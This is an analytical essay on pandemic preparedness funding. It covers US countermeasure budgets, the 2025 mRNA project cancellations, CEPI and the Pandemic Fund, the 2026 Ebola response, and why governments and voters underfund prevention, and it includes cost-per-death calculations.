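In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said these vaccines do not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and promised to fund vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. In May the department had already canceled Moderna's contract for a pandemic flu vaccine, arguing that mRNA technology was under-tested.

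Critics replied that mRNA vaccines are the fastest to design and make, and that they prevent severe illness much better than they prevent infection. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, called the August decision the most dangerous he had seen in 50 years in public health.

Kennedy had a point about infection, and the previous administration had also wanted vaccines that block transmission and withstand new variants. But preventing deaths depends mostly on preventing severe illness. One CDC study found the updated boosters 57% effective against hospitalization compared with no vaccination, and another found 84% among people 65 and older, Axios reported in late 2022. Those are good results against a virus that had already mutated several times.

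The government's alternative, a flu vaccine made from whole inactivated viruses that NIH is testing, could also be valuable. It protected animals against a wide range of strains. If it works as well in people, the government could stockpile a vaccine for almost any flu pandemic before it starts. But it would not help against a new virus from another family, where developing a vaccine quickly matters most.

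The $500 million was cheap if the projects had any real chance of making vaccines available sooner. Earlier we valued each day gained at $400 million a year, assuming a 2% annual chance of a severe pandemic. Over ten years, each day gained is worth $4 billion, so the projects would break even if they made vaccines available only about three hours sooner. The cancellation does less harm if companies continue the work with their own money, but they have little reason to for viruses that aren't yet making anyone ill.

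### Changes at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases

In early 2026, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) received orders to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* describes this as part of a broader reorganization, first reported by *Nature*. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget pays for research on dangerous pathogens and on defenses against emerging diseases, radiation and chemicals.

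NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote in January that the institute would focus on the infectious diseases that most affect Americans now, and on allergies and autoimmune disease. Nahid Bhadelia of Boston University replied that the threats would remain and the country would be less prepared for them.

Bhattacharya's position is understandable if the aim is to help patients this year, but it's much weaker as a way to minimize expected deaths, since most expected pandemic deaths come from rare events. Renaming a research program doesn't necessarily change the research, though, and much of this work also helps with ordinary infections. ASPR does expect some real change, and says the NIH figures in its July 2026 estimate are too high because they predate the institute's new priorities.

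The government has also lost some of its ability to coordinate. In June 2025 officials idled the White House pandemic office that Congress had created in the 2022 act. By early 2026, layoffs and resignations had cut the NIH workforce by about 20%.

### Spending per expected death

The $6.7 billion for fiscal 2025 is about $64,000 per expected death if pandemics kill an average of 105,000 people a year in the United States, or about $220,000 if the average is 30,000.

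The sum covers more than pandemics. Chemical and nuclear threats account for about 5% of the five-year estimate. Research on drug-resistant bacteria and similar infections cost at least $930 million in 2025, or 14% of the total, but the estimates of expected deaths don't include deaths from bacteria. Excluding these categories leaves about $5.4 billion, or $51,000 to $180,000 per expected death. That amount still includes defenses against anthrax and smallpox.

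These figures are much higher than the $13,000 to $44,000 we calculated for 2017, mostly because they include more kinds of programs. The 2017 range covered only programs for influenza and emerging diseases. Adding programs that served several threats raises it to $74,000 to $260,000, slightly above the 2025 range. The two totals include different programs, so the comparison doesn't prove that spending fell, but it shows no sign of a large increase after COVID-19.

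The table shows what each death averted costs if the full $6.7 billion prevents a given share of expected deaths.

| Share of expected deaths prevented | Cost per death averted, if 30,000 expected | Cost per death averted, if 105,000 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $22 million | $6.4 million |
| 10% | $2.2 million | $640,000 |
| 30% | $740,000 | $210,000 |

At a VSL of $10 million, the spending breaks even if it prevents 670 deaths a year. That is 0.6% of expected deaths under the higher estimate and 2.2% under the lower one, and the program probably prevents that many. The estimate that assumes rich countries are far better protected puts expected deaths at 7,000 a year. The program would then have to prevent almost 10% of them, which is much less certain.

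Closing the $33.5 billion gap would cost another $11.2 billion a year from 2027 to 2029. To justify that cost, the extra spending would have to prevent about 1,100 more deaths a year, or 1% to 4% of the expected number. This spending is harder to justify than the existing budget, because the agencies have presumably already paid for some of the most useful measures.

### What better preparation would be worth

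Shulman and Thornley's figure of up to $32 billion a year for cutting the annual risk of a COVID-scale pandemic by 0.2 percentage points includes economic losses as well as deaths. They think such a cut is easily achievable, because pandemics this bad happen about once a century, which puts the annual risk at about 1%, and the cut would remove only a fifth of that.

Having vaccines several months sooner could plausibly reduce the damage from every pandemic by a fifth, which is worth as much as preventing one pandemic in five. "Easily" seems too strong a word for prevention on that scale. If the annual chance of a pandemic is 2%, the required reduction falls to a tenth.

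The $32 billion depends on an October 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 would cost the country $16 trillion. They assumed 625,000 deaths, and the confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million. But nearly half of their total was $7.6 trillion in lost output over many years, and the economy recovered much faster than forecasters then expected. If we double the deaths and count only the $860 billion in output lost during the first year, the total falls to about $13 trillion, and a cut of 0.2 points is worth about $27 billion a year.

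Using the original $16 trillion figure, we can compare how much each proposal would have to reduce the annual risk, or the damage by an equivalent amount, to break even.

| Spending | Cost per year | Break-even cut in annual risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the four budget lines since 2020, after inflation | $0.3 billion | 0.002 |
| 2021 White House plan | $6.5–9.3 billion | 0.04–0.06 |
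| Gap in the 2026 multiyear estimate | $11.2 billion | 0.07 |
| $88.2 billion request | $17.6 billion | 0.11 |
| Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures | $30 billion | 0.19 |

Shulman and Thornley's package only just passes at a cut of 0.2 points, and it narrowly fails with the $13 trillion figure. About $12 billion of its yearly cost is for the full Nucleic Acid Observatory. Without the observatory, the package is essentially the $88.2 billion request continued for ten years, and it passes comfortably at the same cut, even with the $13 trillion figure.

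In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan evaluated a narrower investment of $60 billion in vaccine factories and supplies, followed by $5 billion a year to maintain them. The goal was to be able to vaccinate 70% of the world's population within six months of a new pandemic. They estimated a net benefit of hundreds of billions of dollars. The program would cost an average of $11 billion a year over ten years, almost exactly the gap in the multiyear estimate. If the United States paid for all of it, the benefit at home would have to equal a 0.07-point cut in its own risk to justify the cost. Many of the people vaccinated sooner would live in other countries, so the program is easier to justify if those countries share the cost.

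## International preparedness funds

Governments and foundations have set up two funds to share the cost of preparedness. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), founded in 2017, pays for vaccines against diseases likely to cause epidemics. The Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank in 2022, pays for surveillance, laboratories and trained staff in poorer countries. Donors have promised the two funds a total of about $1 billion a year, less than a sixth of what Congress gave US agencies for medical countermeasures in fiscal 2025.

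### CEPI and the 100-day vaccine

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) started with $460 million from Norway, Germany, Japan and two foundations. It sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit.

CEPI's next plan, for 2027 to 2031, costs $3.6 billion. When CEPI launched the plan in February 2026, it had $1.1 billion and asked for the other $2.5 billion. The goal is to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which the White House also adopted as a goal in 2021. CEPI wants to develop vaccines against known viruses such as Lassa and Nipah, and to study most of the virus families that could cause an international emergency. It would also pay for vaccine technologies that developers can quickly adapt to a new virus, and secure access to factories that can make 1 billion to 2 billion doses.

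In September 2026 Norway pledged $106 million, the UK pledged up to $134 million, and Ethiopia promised to keep contributing, according to CEPI (2026). The Norwegian and British pledges alone add up to CEPI's stated total of $240 million, so Ethiopia's contribution must be small or undecided. The pledges cover just under a tenth of the $2.5 billion.

CEPI has supported more than 50 vaccine candidates and 25 platform projects. It also helped run COVAX, which delivered nearly 2 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses and, according to CEPI, averted millions of deaths. That claim depends on which estimate of deaths prevented per dose is right. Watson and colleagues' estimate implies one death prevented for every 280 doses, so 2 billion doses would have prevented about 7 million deaths. At Ioannidis's rate of one for every 5,400 doses, they would have prevented about 370,000. Other organizations also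 paid for and delivered those doses, so CEPI deserves only part of the credit.

The new plan is meant to save lives by making vaccines available sooner. CEPI cites an estimate that more than 8 million people would have survived COVID-19 if vaccines had been available within 100 days. Suppose such a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, and the plan raises the chance of having a vaccine within 100 days by 10 percentage points. The plan would then avert 16,000 expected deaths a year (8 million × 2% × 10%) at an annual cost of $720 million, or $45,000 per death averted.

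The estimate of 8 million may be much too high, since some of the same researchers used a similar model to estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths. If the 8 million is eight times too high, the cost rises to $360,000 per death averted, which is still far below $10 million. The calculation leaves out the cost of making and delivering the vaccine during the pandemic, but governments would pay most of that for a slower vaccine too.

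### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund opened with $1.4 billion in pledges, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reports that the latest fundraising round sought at least $2 billion but had $982 million after a pledging event in Brazil. The Pandemic Fund's *Investment Case 2025-2027* (2024) dates that result to October 31, 2024. Including pledges made at other times, total pledges had reached nearly $3 billion by June 2026 (Pandemic Fund (2026)).

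The fund has awarded $1.4 billion of this in grants. It gave about $900 million to 47 projects in the first two rounds and $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, according to a Pandemic Fund brief (2026). It then opened a smaller round for high-risk countries that hadn't yet received a grant.

The Pandemic Fund describes its portfolio as worth $11.5 billion, but 88% of that is money promised by others. Recipient countries have promised $4.0 billion, and international partners, mostly development banks, have promised $6.1 billion. The fund says its grants "unlocked" these sums, but some of the money would surely have gone to health systems anyway. According to the fund's latest report, by mid-2025 partners had paid 45% of what they promised for the first two funding rounds and countries had paid 21.5%. Together they had paid about $2.1 billion of the $6 billion promised, although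 many of the projects had only recently begun.

The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) lists more than 140,000 health workers trained and 12,000 facilities improved. These numbers measure activity and don't show whether the trained workers will catch the next outbreak. A better measure is the 7-1-7 target, which gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first steps of a response. Countries met the target in 52% of the 31 outbreaks they tracked, up from 14% previously. The earlier figure covered only a handful of outbreaks, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

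### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

On May 17, 2026, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. By September 13 the outbreak had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). It is the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no vaccine, treatment or quick, reliable test.

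The Pandemic Fund offered up to $220.6 million for the Ebola response about two weeks after the declaration, but hardly any of it was new money. Up to $175.7 million came from projects already running in nine countries, and the other $44.9 million came from approving planned projects sooner, according to the fund's statement in allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). The fund had provided $129 million for mpox in a similar way. Paying for laboratories and health workers during an outbreak can leave a country better prepared afterwards, so the money may still serve part of its original purpose. But a fund with no separate reserve for emergencies has to delay some preparedness work whenever one occurs.

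National governments also provided money. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention released $107 million in June. By then, responders had received less than 10% of what donors had pledged, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). The UK committed £78 million, about $105 million (*UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026)). These two sums and the one above total roughly $430 million, or more than $120,000 for each person who had died by mid-September.

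The outbreak was also an early test of both funds, and the results are discouraging. On August 27, 102 days after the emergency declaration, CEPI announced up to $16.5 million for a fifth vaccine candidate, which had not yet entered human trials (CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026)). In mid-September there was still no licensed vaccine. However, the plan meant to achieve the 100-day goal doesn't start until 2027, and CEPI got five candidates into development within about three months.

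The DRC already had an active Pandemic Fund project when the virus spread. That is weak evidence against the fund, because fighting in the east and the lack of a good test would have made this outbreak hard to stop with almost any level of preparation.

### Pledges compared with the estimated need

In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Pledges to the Pandemic Fund average about $750 million a year over its first four years, or 7% of that amount. Adding the $6.1 billion promised by international partners raises the share to about 22%, if the partners would not otherwise have spent any of that money on preparedness.

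Countries have applied for more than six times as much as the fund had to give. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since governments have good reason to apply for grants that cost them little. The $10.5 billion is an estimate of what it would cost to fill gaps, and doesn't show that filling them is worth the money. But CEPI cites an estimate by Glennerster, Snyder and Tan that future pandemics will cost the world an average of more than $700 billion a year. At that rate, spending $10.5 billion a year breaks even if it reduces losses by only 1.5%.

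World leaders discussed pandemic preparedness at the United Nations on September 25, 2026, and "renewed their commitment" to it (WHO, 2026, *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics*). The July draft of their declaration (United Nations, 2026) calls the world "still insufficiently prepared". It says that the spread of disease calls for the widest possible cooperation, but that states bear the primary responsibility for their own people's health. The General Assembly later adopted the declaration with three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*), but such declarations don't oblige anybody to pay.

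Countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty, in 2025, but it isn't in force yet, and they still have to agree on how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them. They now hope to do so by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Meanwhile, the money available for health in poorer countries is shrinking. *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026) cites a projection that health aid in 2030 will be more than 25% below its 2024 level. Preparedness has to compete for the remaining money with treatment for people who are already ill.

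### Spending per expected death worldwide

The table divides each fund's annual funding by the two global estimates of expected pandemic deaths. The first row includes the $1.1 billion that CEPI had in February and the $240 million pledged in September, spread over five years.

| Funding | Amount per year | Per expected death, if 720,000 a year | Per expected death, if 2.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
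| CEPI, secured and pledged for 2027–2031 | $268 million | $370 | $110 |
| CEPI, full plan | $720 million | $1,000 | $290 |
| Pandemic Fund, grants awarded | $350 million | $490 | $140 |
| Pandemic Fund, pledges | $750 million | $1,040 | $300 |
| WHO and World Bank estimate of the shortfall | $10.5 billion | $14,600 | $4,200 |

Pledges to the two funds total $400 to $1,400 per expected death. The US figure for fiscal 2025 was $64,000 to $220,000, over 150 times as much. That ratio exaggerates how little the world spends, because it leaves out what other countries spend at home and because American vaccine research also protects people abroad, but the gap is still very large. The $120,000 per death for the Ebola response is about 90 to 300 times the amount pledged to the funds per expected pandemic death, although the two figures count deaths differently.

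Nobody has measured how many deaths the funds prevent, but they need to prevent relatively few to break even. Even at $55,000, the lowest VSL that Fan and colleagues use, the $750 million a year pledged to the Pandemic Fund breaks even if it prevents about 13,600 deaths a year. That is 1.9% of the lower estimate of expected deaths and 0.5% of the higher one. At $1.42 million, the VSL for a country with a tenth of US income, the fund breaks even if it prevents about 530 deaths a year.

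### Why countries leave payment to others

These funds seem to be very good value, but countries give them little, partly because each country benefits from what the others pay. A vaccine that CEPI helped develop can protect people in countries that never gave CEPI anything.

Norway, for example, has pledged about $21 million a year, or 3% of the full cost of CEPI's plan. If the plan averts 16,000 deaths a year, spread evenly over the world's population, about 11 of them are Norwegian. At $10 million per death averted, the plan is worth $110 million a year to Norway, about five times its pledge.

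But Norway doesn't decide whether the plan goes ahead. If it gave nothing, and the plan became 3% less effective, Norway could expect about one more death every three years, a loss worth $3.3 million a year. A government that cared only about its own citizens would keep the $21 million, even though it valued the plan at $110 million. If every government reasoned this way, the plan might get almost no money, and all of them would be worse off.

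A refusal to contribute doesn't put the usual upper bound on the value a government places on a life. A country that counts only its own citizens should pay no more, per death averted worldwide, than its VSL multiplied by its share of the world's population. For Norway that is about $7,000, so a price of $45,000 would be too high if it counted only Norwegians. Norway's decision to pay anyway suggests that it also cares about something else, such as foreigners' lives, its economy or its reputation. Even valuing each foreign life at only about $38,000 would be enough to justify the payment.

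The excuse is much weaker for large countries. The United States has 4.2% of the world's people, so on the same reasoning it should pay up to $420,000 per death averted worldwide. CEPI's plan would cost $45,000 per death averted, so it would be worth supporting for the sake of American lives alone. The US might still hold back if it expected others to cover the shortfall, or if its officials thought the plan would achieve far less.

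This problem affects surveillance less than it affects vaccine research, because a country with a new laboratory is the first to benefit from it. This may be one reason recipient countries have promised the Pandemic Fund's projects nearly three times as much as the fund has granted, though they probably already planned to spend some of that money.

### Preparedness as defense spending

One proposed solution is to stop treating preparedness as aid or health spending. In October 2026, speakers at the World Health Summit in Berlin urged governments to treat it as "biodefence", a core part of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). Governments fund armies even in years when they don't expect a war, and defense budgets are far larger than aid budgets. David Reddy, head of the international drug manufacturers'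 federation, warned governments not to neglect long-term biological risks because of more immediate geopolitical crises.

The federation co-hosted the panel, and its members would sell many of the products a biodefense budget would buy. CEPI's chair, Jane Halton, was also on the panel. Some of the claims need checking, though the speakers' interest doesn't make them wrong. Reddy said drug-resistant infections could kill 39 million people between 2025 and 2050, which "outstrips pandemics". That is about 1.5 million deaths a year, twice the lower estimate of expected pandemic deaths but well below the higher one.

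US experience gives the proposal some support, since biodefense funding was much steadier than pandemic influenza funding. But the same priorities led the government to keep buying anthrax vaccine instead of replacing its masks.

Funding preparedness through defense budgets would also do little to make countries pay for each other's protection. A defense ministry has good reason to stockpile vaccine at home and much less reason to equip a laboratory in the DRC, even if the laboratory would prevent more deaths. The case for defense funding is therefore more promising for national stockpiles and factories than for the Pandemic Fund. It might help CEPI if governments came to believe that their own security depended on a 100-day vaccine, but a small country would still be tempted to let larger ones pay for it.

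## Whether the budgets reveal willingness to pay

Very few of the figures in the seven cases put an upper limit on what a government would pay to prevent a death. Most are below the $10 million or more that US agencies normally use for a life, but this is weak evidence that governments care less about pandemic deaths than about road deaths. The table lists the main figures. "Deaths faced" means expected deaths per year, and deaths are American unless marked as worldwide.

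| Case | Spending | Deaths faced | Deaths averted | Implied figure | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense, 2014 request | $6.69 billion a year | 430–43,000 (extinction from engineered pathogens only) | No estimate | $160,000–$16 million per death faced | Neither |
| Biodefense, smallpox vaccine | $505 million | – | 10–1,000 expected | $500,000–$50 million per death averted | Lower |
| Influenza and emerging diseases, 2017 request | $1.33 billion a year | 30,000–105,000 | No estimate | $13,000–$44,000 per death faced | Neither |
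| Surveillance, PREDICT | $21 million a year | 720,000–2.5 million worldwide | No estimate | $8–$29 per death faced | Neither |
| COVID-19 vaccines, committed by August 2020 | $11 billion | – | 3,000–750,000 expected | $15,000–$3.7 million per death averted | Lower |
| COVID-19 vaccines, outcome | $62 billion | – | 104,000–2.27 million | $27,000–$600,000 per death averted | Neither |
| COVID-19 vaccine capacity that governments didn't buy | $40 billion | – | 300,000 worldwide | $133,000 per death averted | Upper, but unreliable |
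| COVID-19 precautions | $860 billion in lost output | – | 800,000–2.17 million | $400,000–$1.1 million per death averted | Neither |
| COVID-19 mandates, spring 2020 | $75 billion in lost output | – | 33,000 | $2.3 million per death averted | Lower |
| US countermeasures, fiscal 2025 | $6.7 billion a year | 30,000–105,000 | No estimate | $64,000–$220,000 per death faced | Neither |
| US request that Congress didn't fund, 2022 | $17.6 billion a year | 30,000–105,000 | No estimate | $170,000–$590,000 per death faced | Neither |
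| CEPI and Pandemic Fund, pledges | $1.0 billion a year | 720,000–2.5 million worldwide | No estimate | $400–$1,400 per death faced | Neither |

The lower bounds depend on what officials believed when they acted, and the smallpox range also assumes the vaccine would save 100,000 people in an attack. The only upper bound is unreliable. The extra vaccine capacity would have paid for itself in economic output, so a low value on life can't explain why governments didn't buy it.

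The 2022 request could supply a better upper bound. Suppose lawmakers thought funding it would prevent 5% of expected deaths, or 1,500 to 5,250 a year. Turning it down would then mean they valued each death averted at less than $3.4 million to $11.7 million. But we don't know what lawmakers believed, and the top of that range is above $10 million, so even this refusal is compatible with valuing lives as highly as US agencies do.

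### Three patterns in the spending

Governments spend far more once a crisis has started. BARDA's spending on COVID-19 vaccines far exceeded the four main preparedness lines in the fiscal 2020 budget. In 2026 the State Department announced $270 million for the Ebola response (KFF, 2026), nearly as much as the CDC's annual budget line for protecting public health abroad.

Some of this difference is sensible. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, a vaccine factory is 50 times as likely to be needed once a pandemic has begun. A government that always places the same value on a life should therefore spend much more during a pandemic. But this doesn't justify neglecting things that money can't buy quickly in a crisis, such as masks in 2020.

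Defenses against deliberate attack have also received more than defenses against natural disease. In fiscal 2004, biodefense got over 140 times as much as pandemic influenza. Whether biodefense got more per expected death depends on the forecast. The $835 million requested for biodefense alone in 2014 was about $19,000 per expected death by the experts' median forecast for engineered pathogens, which is within the range for natural disease, but $1.9 million by the superforecasters' forecast. Most of the spending came long before these forecasts, though, and the record of actual attacks gave officials much less reason for it than the forecasts would have.

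Finally, the four lines are only slightly larger now than before COVID-19, after inflation.

### Whether the public values these lives less

Perhaps people care less about dying in a pandemic than about dying in other ways. Pike, Shogren and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Risk*, surveyed 321 Americans in 2013 and another 357 in early 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. They asked respondents to choose between policies that would prevent different numbers of deaths from pandemics, terrorist attacks and environmental disasters. In the first survey, respondents valued preventing one terrorism death as much as preventing nearly 1.5 pandemic deaths, and preventing one death from an environmental disaster as much as preventing two pandemic deaths.

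These answers barely changed after Ebola. Pike and colleagues applied them to the Department of Transportation's figure at the time, $9.4 million, and estimated the value of preventing a pandemic death at $4.0 million before the outbreak and $4.4 million after it.

The estimates are fragile. *Global Environmental Risk* (Shogren 2015), a set of slides with preliminary results from the same project, gives values of $1.7 million before Ebola and $16 million after. The slides concluded that complacency had "vanished", but the published paper concluded that it hadn't. The slides also report that the average person would want nearly 500,000 lives saved in return for paying $5 a year. If 240 million adults each paid that, the total would be $1.2 billion, or $2,400 per life.

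*Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) offers some independent support for valuing terrorism risks differently from other risks. It suggests that dread and lack of control could double the appropriate VSL for terrorism. But neither a factor of two nor the factor of 3.5 in the preliminary results can explain a budget 140 times as large, particularly when natural pandemics probably kill far more people on average.

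### What people say they would pay

In January 2023, YouGov asked 2,000 Americans how much they would contribute each year to an effective system for stopping outbreaks. PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network's *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) reports a median answer of $25 and a mean of $580. Multiplied by 144 million taxpayers, the median comes to $3.6 billion a year and the mean to $83.5 billion.

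The median is close to the $3.2 billion that Congress provided for the four budget lines in fiscal 2026, and the mean would nearly pay for the five-year request made in 2022 in a single year. Cost-benefit analysts normally use the mean because they want to measure the total benefit, but a politician who needs a majority has more reason to care about the median.

The mean is unreliable. The analysts dropped 183 answers that exceeded the respondent's income or came from people who hadn't reported their income, but they kept at least one answer of $240,000, which alone adds about $130 to the mean. Of the remaining respondents, 36% said they would pay nothing. The two organizations that commissioned the poll also campaign for preparedness. Respondents were valuing a "reliable and effective" system, which no budget can guarantee.

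European surveys give somewhat higher medians. *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases* (Himmler, van Exel and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey that asked 3,140 people in six countries how much extra tax they would pay for an international system to detect and contain outbreaks. The median was €10 a month per household and the mean was €21.80. These figures exclude people who said that paying was the government's job and those who offered more than 5% of their income. The paper estimates a total of €6.5 billion a year, using the median and assuming that only half of households would pay. That is roughly ten times the annual cost of CEPI's full plan.

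The researchers repeated the survey in March and April 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading across Europe. *Did the COVID-19 pandemic change the willingness to pay* (Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer, 2021) reports that mean willingness to pay rose from about €20 to €28 a month and the median from €9 to €13. But the 650 people who took both surveys hardly changed their answers, so the increase may partly reflect differences between the samples. Such increases could also be temporary if fear drives them. *Does timing matter* finds that people would pay more for a COVID-19 booster in the weeks after news of a possible exposure, and that this effect may fade.

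A more serious problem is that people gave nearly the same answer whatever the health benefit. In 2018 they would pay a mean of €21 a month to halve a 4% chance of a year in bad health, and €22 to halve a 4% chance of immediate death. Over a year, the second payment comes to €264, which implies a value of about €13,000 per life. In *Willingness to pay for health gains*, people would pay €24.23 a month to cut their chance of immediate death from 60% to 20%, or about €730 per life over a year. That is implausibly low as a value people place on their own lives. The answers probably show roughly what people consider a reasonable contribution to a good cause, so dividing them by deaths averted tells us very little.

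### Whether officials underestimated the risk

Low budgets would also make sense if officials thought pandemics were much rarer than they are. Ordinary people do seem to underestimate their own exposure to disasters. *National survey evidence on disasters and relief* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2006) reports that most respondents rated their own chance of dying in various natural disasters as below average.

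This explanation doesn't fit the agencies well. HHS had estimated before COVID-19 that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks, and the White House's 2021 plan assumed a higher annual risk than the simulations suggest. Lawmakers may have known less. But if ignorance had been the main reason for low spending, spending should have risen and stayed high after a pandemic killed more than 1.2 million Americans.

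A shock can cause a lasting increase in preparedness spending. After September 11 and the anthrax letters, annual biodefense spending rose by $3.7 billion within a year and was still far above its old level a decade later. COVID-19 killed about 400 times as many Americans as those attacks, yet the four preparedness budget lines have grown by only about $310 million a year after inflation. These lines cover fewer programs than the biodefense totals, but that can't explain a gap this large.

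Lawmakers may have wrongly concluded that the next pandemic was a century away. Polls are mixed on whether the public thinks so. In the YouGov poll, 61% agreed that the country was in an era of increasing pandemic risk, but the question listed four alarming diseases and said that outbreaks could "land at our doorstep in a matter of days". Rascius (2025), in *How likely is a new pandemic in the future*, reports that only 44% of Democrats, 27% of independents and 25% of Republicans considered infectious diseases more of a threat than before, but the others could have thought the risk was unchanged and still high.

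### Whether voters reward prevention

Officials might understand the risk and still do little about it if prevention doesn't win votes. The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which covers more than 3,000 US counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compares changes in each county's vote with federal spending there over the previous three years, both on relief after natural disasters and on preparedness such as flood control. Comparing each county with itself removes the effect of permanent differences, such as some places flooding more often or always voting Republican.

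Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

This was probably a bad use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and $15 in total. The $15 is an average over existing projects, and the next project might be worth less. Statistical error alone allows anything from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return.

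They also tested why voters responded this way. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. Clearing debris won no votes, and neither did preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The result for preparedness projects suggests that the delay in getting credit, which may go to a later president, isn't the main problem. Vaccine stockpiles and sewage testing, like debris clearing, provide collective benefits, whereas many people received COVID-19 relief as a check.

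However, the study provides little direct evidence about pandemics. None of its preparedness categories is specific to disease, and it counts HHS's emergency fund, which now pays for BARDA and the stockpile, as relief.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results. Even most Trump voters said the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19.

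The surveys also described governors who had or hadn't raised spending, with any increase accompanied by higher taxes and cuts to other programs. Raising prevention spending improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, similarly says 77% of people in its poll were more likely to back a candidate who supports preparedness funding (BIO), though its members would receive some of that money.

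To check that people weren't just giving respectable answers, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all similar referendums, a difference of about one referendum. The approvals do show that voters will pay for prevention when offered a specific project, at least for dams and flood control.

Both studies can be right, because people in the survey learned exactly what the governor had done, whereas few real voters know whether the president restocked the masks. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If so, Congress can spend less on prevention than voters would like without losing their votes. This explains low pandemic budgets better than public indifference does, although nobody has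 repeated the county study with pandemic spending.

### Companies and agencies that defend their programs

Voters' lack of attention gives more influence to the companies and agencies that benefit from particular programs. The government kept buying Emergent's anthrax vaccine for the stockpile while the stockpile was short of masks, and BioWatch continued for years after audits criticized it.

The natural disaster data show a similar shift toward security. Preparedness spending, excluding grants to firefighters, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. If we include those grants, most of which were related to terrorism, spending rose to $3.55.

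If organized suppliers protect budgets, programs that buy products should do better than programs that pay public employees. Since 2020 this has been partly true:

| Program | Change from fiscal 2020 to 2026, after inflation |
|---|---|
| BARDA development | +46% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | +11% |
| Pandemic influenza | −7% |
| Project BioShield | −10% |
| State and local preparedness grants | −15% |
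| Hospital preparedness | −32% |

Suppliers seem to influence what the government buys more than how much it spends in total. The two grant programs did worst, but BioShield also lost ground, even though it buys from companies that often have no other customers. Another plausible explanation for BARDA's increase is that it had just helped pay for successful COVID-19 vaccines.

### Why COVID-19 didn't raise spending for long

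Partisan conflict is an obvious reason the large plans failed. KFF found that trust in health agencies fell between 2020 and 2022, especially among Republicans. In 2025, 68% of Democrats but 32% of Republicans said that a vaccine should be the government's top priority in a new pandemic, according to Rascius. The largest proposals also depended on bills that Republicans opposed for other reasons.

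But partisan conflict doesn't explain everything. Congress agreed on the PREVENT Pandemics Act in 2022, so the parties could cooperate when little money was involved. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided 27% more for the four budget lines than a Republican president had requested. Partisan conflict seems to have blocked a large increase without creating much pressure for cuts.

Debt is a weaker explanation. The $88.2 billion request was less than 2% of the roughly $5 trillion the government had just spent on relief. Debt may have made lawmakers reluctant to start new programs, but it doesn't explain why they considered this one expendable. Republicans' argument that earlier bills had already provided billions applies more specifically to this program, though most of that money was for the COVID-19 emergency.

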